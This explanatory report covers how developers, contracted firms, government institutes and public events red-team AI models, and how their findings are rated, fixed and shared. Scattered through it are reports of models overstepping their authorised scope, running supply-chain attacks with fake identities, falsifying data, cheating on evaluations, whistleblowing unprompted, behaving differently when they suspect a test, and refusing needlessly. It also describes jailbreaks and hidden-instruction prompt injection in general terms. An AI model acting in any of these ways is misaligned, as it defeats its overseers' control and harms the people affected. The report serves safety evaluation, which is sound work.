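A useful record contains the full exchange, the type of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for that rating. Agents are harder to document because a flaw may depend on a long series of tool calls. OpenAI therefore asked Astra's testers to submit the whole sequence of an attack so that its staff could reproduce it. The airline would need the uploaded receipt, the conversation and the voucher tool's log. Because the same model can respond differently each time, an engineer with only a screenshot might try something similar once, get a sensible answer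 and close the report.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

The company's staff then check each finding against its policies. If no policy covers a finding, they have to write one or decide how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and companies may disagree about what is acceptable. The company makes the final decision, so a poor policy can lead it to approve behaviour that is a real problem. For example, if a tester complains that the airline's chatbot keeps urging a bereaved passenger to rebook, the staff might decide that the chatbot is working as intended.

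To rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent, OpenAI first checked how much forbidden behaviour an attack unlocked. It then checked whether the model could still do skilled work under the attack, because a jailbroken model may comply but give answers too poor to be dangerous. For hacking, OpenAI used ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks.

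None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, though they may have found narrower tricks that fell short of them. Other companies may use different criteria, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company is working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### Repair, retest and publication

Engineers can fix a flaw by retraining the model, adding a filter or limiting what the system can do. The airline can't retrain a model it rents, but it can replace last year's fare rules, cap the value of vouchers and report the remaining flaws to the developer.

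According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a secondhand summary, OpenAI took one business day to fix problems behind an attack that worked about half the time. British government testers examining OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse met with the company about once a week. Such regular contact lets testers attack a repair soon after engineers make it. If a company retests only with the original attack, it may have blocked one wording without fixing the weakness.

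The developer also decides whether to release the product. For Astra, the outside firms supplied evidence but had no vote on the release. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership approved the launch.

OpenAI then published a summary that left out details that might help attackers. A good public account includes the versions tested, the dates, the subjects covered, the testers' backgrounds and examples that influenced decisions. The testers may be unable to add anything because their contracts often require confidentiality.

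### One finding from start to finish: GPT-4o's voice imitation

The 2024 case in which GPT-4o imitated its users' voices involved nearly all of these steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), external testing ran in four phases from early March to late June. Ten people first tested an early version that could answer only one message at a time. Thirty then tested versions with early safeguards, and 65 tested later candidates. In the final phase, 65 testers held live conversations through the iPhone app.

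GPT-4o imitated voices without being asked, so training it to refuse suspicious requests would not have solved the problem. OpenAI chose a simpler rule, that the assistant should always use the preset voice. This is easy to test because a program can compare the assistant's voice with the preset one without judging anyone's intentions.

To fix the problem, OpenAI trained the model on example answers spoken in the preset voices. It also built a classifier that checks the voice while the model is speaking and cuts off the answer if the voice doesn't match.

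OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of various people. The classifier detected every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one alarm in 20 to 25 was false. In real use, where imitation is rare, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of alarms. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguard ended some conversations unnecessarily, especially in languages other than English.

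The model could still imitate people after the repair, and OpenAI relied on the classifier to stop it. The automated test is important for later versions because a change to either the model or the classifier could bring the problem back. OpenAI also used the testers' recordings, which covered many accents, to check whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

### How people and machines divide the work

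OpenAI's automated tests might well have missed the voice imitation, which a person listening would notice at once. The tests mostly scored transcripts of what GPT-4o said, and a transcript doesn't show whose voice was used.

Automated attackers can produce more attacks than human testers. In early work at Google DeepMind, one language model generated about 500,000 questions for another, called Gopher, and a scoring program picked out the bad answers. A few percent of the questions drew offensive replies. This method can only find harms that the scoring program detects, and a harmful reply that it misses is counted as acceptable.

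Automated attackers have also tended to repeat known tricks or produce new ones that don't work. OpenAI tried to correct this in 2024 by using one model to generate forbidden goals, such as getting instructions for stealing a car, and training another to achieve them. It rewarded the second model both for succeeding and for trying attacks that differed from its previous ones.

By 2026, the scale of testing was much larger. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI's internal testers and their tools could also see Astra's written reasoning and the private rules behind its safeguards.

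These internal searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. The outside firms, which also combined people with automated tools, reported none that met the severity criteria. The difference could come from the insiders' better access, their computing power or a different standard for what counted, so it doesn't show that automated tools are better than people at finding jailbreaks.

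### Turning findings into regression tests

A regression test checks whether a change has brought back an old fault. OpenAI ran previously known jailbreaks, and systematic variations of them, against Astra and found no material regressions. It also used 1,810 prompt injection attacks from contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

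A fixed set of old attacks can make a new model look better than it is. In its other jailbreak tests, OpenAI expected earlier models to score badly because it had designed the attacks to beat them. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training.

Smaller companies can now build such tests with free tools. RAMPART, which Microsoft released in May 2026, lets engineers turn a red-team finding into a test that runs whenever someone changes an AI agent. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), engineers are supposed to write and run the tests themselves and treat a failure like any other bug. RAMPART is most developed for testing prompt injection through documents, emails and support tickets.

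The airline could use RAMPART to test the receipt with hidden instructions. The test would give the chatbot the receipt and check whether it used the voucher tool, regardless of what it wrote in the chat. Because the chatbot might behave differently each time, RAMPART can repeat the test and apply a pass mark. Microsoft's example requires an action to be safe in at least 80% of runs. That would be far too lenient for vouchers, since one malicious receipt in five could still work.

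The number of runs matters too. If the attack succeeds 5% of the time, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time, and 50 runs about 8% of the time. A test covers only the attack it contains, so someone who hides the instructions in a different way may still succeed, even though Microsoft describes an issue as "permanently covered" once it has a test.

### Comparing the formats

The steps are similar whether a company invites experts, hires a firm, offers a bounty or holds a public event, but the formats differ in time, payment and access.

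| Format | Time | Payment | Access | What it tends to find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited experts | About four months for GPT-4o; as little as 5 hours a year for a member of OpenAI's network | Payment for time worked | Often unreleased versions, under a confidentiality agreement | New kinds of risk, and errors that only a specialist would notice |
| Contracted firm | Set by contract | A negotiated fee | Can include grey-box access and a private test copy | Repeatable ways around safeguards |
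| Bug bounty | Often open-ended | A reward for each accepted finding | Usually the released product | Individual flaws that someone can demonstrate and that fall within the published scope |
| Public event | The length of the event | Often none, sometimes prizes | Whatever the organisers provide | A wide variety of failures, of uneven quality |

Prices are hard to compare. Ahmad and colleagues give none, but they warn that OpenAI's form of red teaming takes so much time and money that organisations with fewer resources may be unable to do it at scale. A company that runs a bounty pays only for results, which may make the bounty look cheaper, but its staff must still read every submission, useful or not.

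A small contracted team would probably be the best start for the airline. The chatbot can cancel real flights, so the airline has good reason not to invite strangers to attack the live version. A public event would also produce many odd conversations but perhaps few tests of the voucher tool. The airline could add a lawyer for a day or two to check the refund advice. A bounty would make more sense later, once the airline has fixed the flaws the team found and has someone to handle the reports.

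## What have outside testers found that insiders missed?

Outside testers may report flaws that insiders already knew about or had not yet looked for. Suppose an airline hires a security firm to test its chatbot, and within a week the firm reports that the chatbot quotes last year's refund rules. The airline's staff may have known for a month and put off the repair, they may have planned to check the fare folder the following week, or they may have already checked it and found nothing. The staff missed the flaw only in the last case, but the firm's report would be the same in all three.

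Companies rarely publish what their own staff already knew, so readers have to judge from indirect evidence what insiders missed. Timing is probably the most useful evidence. A flaw that outsiders find in a product already on sale is stronger evidence than one they find in an early prototype, because staff might still have found the prototype's flaw before launch. It also helps to know whether the company tested for the same problem itself, and what it found.

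### ChatGPT agent

The best-documented case is ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run code and read a user's files. OpenAI released it in July 2025 and, as a precaution, treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Most of the outside testing therefore focused on its safeguards against biological misuse, though the last group in the table looked for security holes. The figures come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

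| Testers | Access | Findings | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 members of OpenAI's tester network, all with doctorates relevant to biosafety | Pre-release product with early versions of its safeguards | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk threshold | Patched each of the 16 or decided that the content was allowed |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | 40 hours of testing over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities, which overcame some layers of defence but not all | No specific repair described |
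| UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | Prototypes, internal policies and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations | 7 universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, over four rounds | Patched all 7 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Early access, then the released product | 2 security vulnerabilities | Fixed both within one business day |

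The 16 specialists believed 110 of their submissions showed unsafe behaviour. They considered the other 69 probably safe but worth reviewing, including 25 complaints that the agent had been too cautious. Fewer than one submission in ten crossed OpenAI's threshold, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of those it patched and how many it allowed. The specialists were attacking early safeguards, so their results are weak evidence that OpenAI's staff would have missed the same problems.

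Their prompts were unusually hard, though. OpenAI later used them to test the model's training on its own, without the surrounding filters. The model responded safely to 87.9% of the specialists' prompts and to 96.9% of a set of risky prompts resembling those from real users, so it failed about four times as often on the specialists' prompts. A company that tested only with prompts like those its users send would have overestimated the training's reliability.

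AISI began work in May 2025 on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards. Its seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering changes, fixes to OpenAI's policy enforcement, and further training for its classifiers. Some flaws were in how OpenAI had configured the whole product rather than in the model.

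OpenAI points out that AISI had information no real attacker would have, and that OpenAI had switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts. Some of the failures would have been much harder to find without these conditions, which makes them less alarming. But if OpenAI's staff hadn't already found the failures, AISI's access doesn't explain why, since the staff presumably had at least as much.

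CAISI's result is the strongest evidence that insiders missed something. Its team apparently found the two vulnerabilities in the released product, after OpenAI's own testing and several rounds of outside testing. OpenAI calls them novel. Combined with a weakness in the AI, they enabled the attack that worked about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using for a session and impersonated the user on other websites.

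CAISI at first thought that the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker. An OpenAI engineer who found them might reasonably have recorded them as harmless. OpenAI credits the discovery to the CAISI team's combination of specialists in computer security and AI agents. This fits the evidence from Sinha and colleagues that red teams tend to test the AI and the ordinary software separately.

CyberScoop described the government testers' findings at OpenAI and Anthropic as "previously undiscovered". That seems right for CAISI's two vulnerabilities but is less certain for the flaws in prototypes, because OpenAI has not published a list of what its staff knew at the time.

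Outside participants also produced a reassuring result. OpenAI had a vendor recruit people with scientific training in fields other than biology to take quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents. Without ChatGPT agent, they averaged 44.7% on one quiz and 37.8% on the other. With it, they averaged 50.5% and 36.9%. These results make a large benefit unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

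### Anthropic's safeguards and GPT-5.5

The same two government bodies tested several versions of the classifiers Anthropic uses to detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because blocking only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

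The flaws found after deployment are good evidence that insiders missed something, since Anthropic had already decided that the safeguards were ready for use. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many of these flaws there were, or whether they included the jailbreak that forced the redesign. If the testers found that jailbreak in a prototype, it shows only that they were useful during development.

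In 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI knew it wanted the model to refuse these requests, and its staff had presumably tried them. The jailbreak therefore probably exposed a gap the staff hadn't noticed, although they may have known of a similar attack and not yet stopped it.

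### GPT-6 Astra: when inside and outside tests disagree

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its authorised scope, and got opposite results when they compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting but unauthorised target nearby. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI took this, along with other tests, as evidence that Astra was better at respecting boundaries.

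AISI based another test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. Each model worked on a difficult security exercise in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first but sometimes treated an automated reply as approval.

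Both organisations ran these tests without Astra's usual protections against hacking, so those protections don't explain the difference. The wording of the task matters a great deal, though. In results OpenAI published at launch, Astra exceeded its scope in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The 12% figure is well below the later 29.2%, perhaps because AISI changed the test or counted differently.

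OpenAI's staff were partly aware of the problem. They had replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as taking a password-like token from a running service without permission. AISI had also reported in July that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). But OpenAI's planted-target test had missed a setting in which Astra overstepped often, and more often than Sol. A week after launch, OpenAI expanded its warning that a test with no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

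The main doubt about AISI's result is that Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation, and might behave differently outside one. A live test would remove that doubt but could do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such a case, in which agents in a routine evaluation acted against real people and organisations. AISI also acknowledges that its method relies on earlier incidents, and that finding kinds of failure no previous model has shown is still an unsolved problem. Outsiders may bring a different list of things to test, but they can still miss failures that are not on it.

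Outside testers sometimes report worse results than insiders, possibly because they disagree about what counts as a flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biological requests and to 97% of those that could serve either good or harmful purposes. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. These figures don't show how many dangerous answers OpenAI overlooked, because the two organizations used different requests and measures. OpenAI counted safe responses, which can include harmless answers, while SecureBio counted only refusals.

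Outsiders' results can also favour a new model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and Astra mentioned being tested in about half of its runs at its highest reasoning setting, so Apollo didn't regard the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of how Astra would normally act.

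Other outside tests measure what a model can do rather than look for flaws. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The result matters to anyone defending a network, but OpenAI had already placed Astra in its highest category for hacking ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI itself missed a mistake in the network's setup that gave the models a better starting position than it intended.

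### Public events

Public events bring in far more people, but there is less evidence about what they add to a company's own testing. The 2023 DEF CON event included participants from 16 community colleges. Later that month, Alan Mislove of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote that the event had shown external red teaming to be an effective way to identify novel risks, but the organisers were still analysing the results that might have supported his conclusion. He could fairly say that having so many people take part was new at the time.

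*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three later exercises that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in the last months of 2024. The first was a pilot with NIST, open to any adult living in the United States. The 457 people enrolled attacked three language models in three invented settings. They tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, false information from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide.

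The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person event at a security conference that October. Four model owners submitted office software that used generative AI, and two teams attacked it. Selecting testers by score is a sensible way to combine a public event with an expert one, since the open round identifies skilled people whom a company would not have thought to invite.

The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for bias across nine countries and their languages. Outsiders are useful here because a team that reads no Thai will miss an insult in Thai however long it tests, and a team that reads it only as a second language may miss one that depends on local history. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced useful data for building benchmarks.

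Several of the researchers who evaluated these exercises worked for Humane Intelligence or its partners, so they were partly judging their own events. The researchers conclude that such exercises can deliver meaningful results, but they don't report how many flaws participants found, or what the models' owners already knew or later fixed. The exercises therefore show that the public will take part and can be organised, but not how much insiders had missed. The NIST pilot also told participants which failures to look for, so someone who extracted a film's ending had found a kind of weakness that the organisers had already listed.

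### Insiders and outsiders on the same product

The software company Salesforce had employees and outsiders test Agentforce for Developers, an AI tool that helps programmers write code. Employees competed for a cash prize in an internal bug bounty, and some showed that the tool might give undue weight to customers' gender when writing code to predict purchases. Other staff then wrote hostile prompts about further risks. Salesforce added safeguards and reports that they reduced problematic outputs from such prompts by 90%. An outside vendor separately tried to make the tool produce biased or toxic material.

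Cha, Lugo and Tan argue in *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products* that internal and external testers each find what the other would miss. That is plausible, but they don't publish the vendor's results. The only number in their article, the 90% figure, comes from the internal work, so it is evidence of how useful insiders can be.

They also advise companies to give a vendor examples of good and bad prompts, review its work along the way and keep the scope narrow. This would probably produce more usable findings, but the vendor might then miss the same problems the staff missed.

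In the jailbreak tests of Astra, only OpenAI's insiders reported important new attacks. This suggests the opposite of CAISI's work on ChatGPT agent, but the insiders had better access than the outside firms.

None of these exercises was a controlled comparison. To run one, the airline would have to give its own staff and an outside team identical copies of the chatbot, with the same access and the same number of hours, and keep each team from seeing the other's findings. Someone who didn't know which team had written each report would then decide which ones described real flaws and merge the duplicates. Companies have little reason to do this, because they would pay twice for the same search and the result might embarrass the team that did worse.

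### Estimating what nobody has found

*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that because OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities red teamers found in ChatGPT agent, it is unclear how hard it would be to find more. Seven repaired jailbreaks could mean that OpenAI has closed nearly all the gaps or that hundreds remain.

Outside testers can measure how much effort it takes to find the next flaw. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025, in its first report on trends in AI, that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Several hours is still not long for a determined attacker, and AISI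 could get around the safeguards of every system it tested.

If two groups test the same product separately, the overlap in the flaws they find gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose the airline's staff find 40 flaws in the chatbot and an outside team finds 25, with 10 appearing on both lists. The outsiders have rediscovered 10 of the staff's 40 flaws, or a quarter. If they were equally good at finding the flaws that the staff missed, their 25 should be about a quarter of all the flaws in the chatbot. The estimate is therefore:

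40 × 25 / 10 = 100 flaws

Together the two groups know of 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 45 that nobody has found. This estimate is rough even when the method's assumptions hold. If the chatbot has 100 flaws, chance could easily make the overlap 8 or 12, and the estimated total would then be 125 or 83.

The more serious problem is that insiders and outsiders tend to find the same flaws. Both will probably try rude messages and obvious refund questions, and both may miss a flaw that appears only when a passenger changes a booking twice in one conversation. Flaws that are easy for everyone to find increase this overlap, and those that are hard for everyone hardly affect it. The chatbot in the next example has 275 flaws, most of them hard to find.

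| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the chatbot | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| Found by staff | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Found by both, on average | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |

The airline would see the same three numbers as before, 40, 25 and 10, and would again estimate 100 flaws. But 220 would remain undiscovered, nearly five times the estimated 45. The estimate is too low because both teams struggle to find the same flaws. They didn't copy each other, and within each column their findings overlap only as much as chance would predict. Any flaws that neither team could ever find don't affect the calculation, however many there are.

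The estimate can also be too high. If the airline asks its staff to check refund answers and the outsiders to attack the booking connection, the lists will barely overlap. With only 2 flaws in common, the formula gives 500, mostly because the two teams were given different work. Shared blind spots are probably the greater danger when both teams have the same instructions, but the estimate is of little use without knowing what each team was told to do.

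Counting AI flaws consistently is also hard. If one team reports that the chatbot promises refunds to bereaved passengers and the other reports that it promises them to sick passengers, somebody must decide whether those are two flaws or one. Counting them as one increases the overlap between the teams' findings and lowers the estimate.

The formula also stops working when companies fix flaws between tests. Companies often have their own staff test first and fix what they find before outsiders arrive, and OpenAI patched its safeguards between AISI's rounds. This is good for users, but outsiders can't find a flaw that has already been fixed, so the overlap between the two lists shrinks towards zero. The airline could avoid this by having outsiders attack an unrepaired copy of the chatbot, with fictional passengers, while its engineers fix the real one.

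## How does expertise from several companies support testing?

Teams with the same background tend to miss the same flaws, so a company gains little by adding another similar team. People with different expertise help more, and the company can find them in its other departments and at other companies, including competitors.

### Combining departments within one company

Bing Chat is an early example of testers from several departments working on one product. According to Microsoft, dozens of security and responsible AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks before its release. Responsible AI staff deal with problems such as stereotyping and harmful content. Microsoft also ran its usual software security checks.

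Security testers think about attackers, while responsible AI specialists also think about ordinary users whose normal questions get harmful answers. Microsoft tested Bing Chat with both kinds of user in mind, then measured how common the problems were and built defences before launch.

Product and legal staff help judge what the testers find. At the airline, a security engineer might discover that the chatbot issues a voucher in response to a forged receipt. The product manager knows that the chatbot can issue vouchers of up to 200 euros without approval, which makes the repair urgent. A lawyer can say whether the airline must honour a voucher that an honest passenger received through the same fault.

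Testers need a lawyer's advice before they begin some tests. Longpre and colleagues warn that if an image generator produces sexual images of children, testers may break the law just by keeping the images as evidence.

Microsoft still has an internal AI Red Team but no longer presents a varied staff as sufficient. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company argues that no single internal team can cover all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist skills that testing now requires. It has therefore added a network of outsiders and agreed to let government institutes test its models.

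### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, in July 2026. So far it consists mainly of gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories choose their own research and don't have to test a Microsoft product. Some study how people could attack or misuse AI models, while others study how AI could help defend computer networks. This research may improve red teaming later, but Microsoft isn't commissioning a red team by funding it.

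The gifts may also be fairly small. The University of Washington received $25,000 for the laboratory of Emily Tseng, who studies digital safety (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*). If all 18 gifts were that size, they would total $450,000. Tseng previously worked at Microsoft Research and contributed to the company's AI safety efforts. Her experience probably makes cooperation easier, but it also means that she knows Microsoft better than the word "external" suggests.

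EXTRA's other part, a network of specialists that Microsoft is building, is closer to external red teaming. The specialists will test systems directly where Microsoft's own staff lack knowledge, for example of a language, a culture or a type of attack. Microsoft's announcement doesn't report any flaws they have found.

### Specialist firms that work for several developers

Developers can also hire firms that already have the expertise. Amazon did this for its Nova models, according to Schrantz (2025), who answered questions from the Brennan Center for Justice on Amazon's behalf. These firms helped Amazon develop red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for deception by models.

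After signing the White House Accord, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Analyse models while OpenAI trains them, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
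| METR | Assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training |

Transluce's task is unusual because it covers OpenAI's tests as well as its models. If OpenAI's staff all forgot to test for something, Transluce might notice the omission before anyone has seen the flaw that the test would have caught.

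Anthropic has also chosen METR to evaluate its Claude models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. The company has contacted SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, among others.

A firm with several clients can use what it learns at one to test the others. If METR learns at Anthropic that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of behaviour, it will know to look for the same gap at OpenAI. Confidentiality agreements may prevent METR from explaining where the idea came from, but its evaluators will remember what they learned. These arrangements are new, though, and in its announcement OpenAI promised reports but presented no findings.

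### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) presents Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own report on the same day. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also ran the tests on their own models for comparison.

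Each company accessed the other's models through the developer API. Both relaxed some of the filters around their own models so the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests. The results therefore show how the models behaved without some of the protections in ChatGPT and the Claude app.

Anthropic relied heavily on automation. A version of Claude invented situations and played the user in long conversations with the model under test. Most scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had taken part, and Anthropic's staff reviewed results by hand.

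| Subject | Tester | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including recipes for bombs. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious. |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled with this to some degree. |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | These were rare, but o3 had high scores in about 4% of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. |
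| Conflicting instructions | OpenAI | When users pushed against the system's instructions, the Claude models kept to them slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the others. |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI | The Claude models generally resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini. |
| Factual accuracy | OpenAI | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. |

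OpenAI acknowledges that Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, so they mostly confirmed its priorities. It found the results more novel on subjects it had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing. In one of Anthropic's fictional scenarios, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought. When executives tried to restore generous supplies to luxury hotels, the model emailed journalists without being told to.

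Testers from a rival company understand AI models very well but may not know the one they are testing. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and in many tests it described tools to OpenAI's models in plain text instead of using OpenAI's own method. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Such errors can make a model look safer than it is, because it can't do harm with a tool it fails to operate. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how well each model could work in Anthropic's setup.

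OpenAI's results have a similar weakness. Its test of conflicting instructions reused attacks that people had found while working with particular models, and OpenAI had designed the test to probe its own models. Claude scored high partly because nobody had looked for its weaknesses in the same way.

The companies also had a commercial interest in the comparison. Both published results in which the other's models did better, which helps their credibility. But the comparison covered only released models, so even a bad result could not have delayed a launch.

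Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers often lack experience with the other company's models. Anthropic would rather publish its test materials so that anyone can use them. Publishing them would reach more companies, but a developer could train its models to pass a published test.

OpenAI and Anthropic have considered testing each other's AI again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September 2026. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the proposed contract would be legally binding, cover commercially available models and bar each company from keeping the other's data. Rai said negotiations were continuing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and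 Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reported that the deal had collapsed at the contract stage, but this remains unconfirmed. None of these accounts describes any new tests.

### Sharing findings through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also learn from one another by sharing what they find in their own models. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for this. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a congressional subcommittee that all six Forum members take part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed the sharing agreement in March 2025.

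The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what members may share with each other: flaws such as jailbreaks, information about people trying to break into or manipulate models, and evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, for instance in hacking or developing biological weapons.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Google, for example, could try jailbreaks that worked on another member's model on its own model, Gemini, and find out the same day whether Gemini has the same weakness. The Forum has also used the exchange to develop test datasets covering biology and hacking requests that could serve either good or harmful purposes.

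The Forum gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many flaws the companies shared or how many they fixed as a result. Participation is voluntary, and a company might withhold an embarrassing finding. The channel also leaves out developers that aren't members, such as xAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers of advanced AI, but that would still exclude the airline and most other businesses that use their models.

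The exchange is separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after something has gone wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report. Companies would probably discuss jailbreaks less if any discussion could lead to a regulatory filing.

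### Government institutes that test several developers

xAI does take part in government testing. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let CAISI and AISI test their models before release, as ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes. Both institutes had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, says that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by these institutes and the agencies they work with. This is plausible because a private biologist can judge whether a protocol would work but is unlikely to know what a hostile state is trying to build.

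The institutes can also compare models from different developers. AISI reported in July that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, which suggested a problem with how the industry trains models. A company testing only its own model might have thought the cheating was peculiar to that model. The 2026 agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI should allow more such comparisons, but ITPro reports only what the parties intend to do.

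### Why companies share flaws

Competing models can have the same problem even when no developer has copied another. Anthropic first reported whistleblowing in its own Claude 4 models and then saw it occasionally in every OpenAI model it tested. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways and probably on much of the same text, so the models are likely to share some problems.

Products that share a component, such as a model, can also share its flaws. Suppose an insurer rents the same model as the airline and lets customers upload photographs of damaged luggage. If hidden text in a receipt can make the airline's chatbot issue a voucher, hidden text in a photograph might make the insurer's chatbot approve a claim. Longpre and colleagues also note that flaws can spread when a company trains an existing model further to adapt it.

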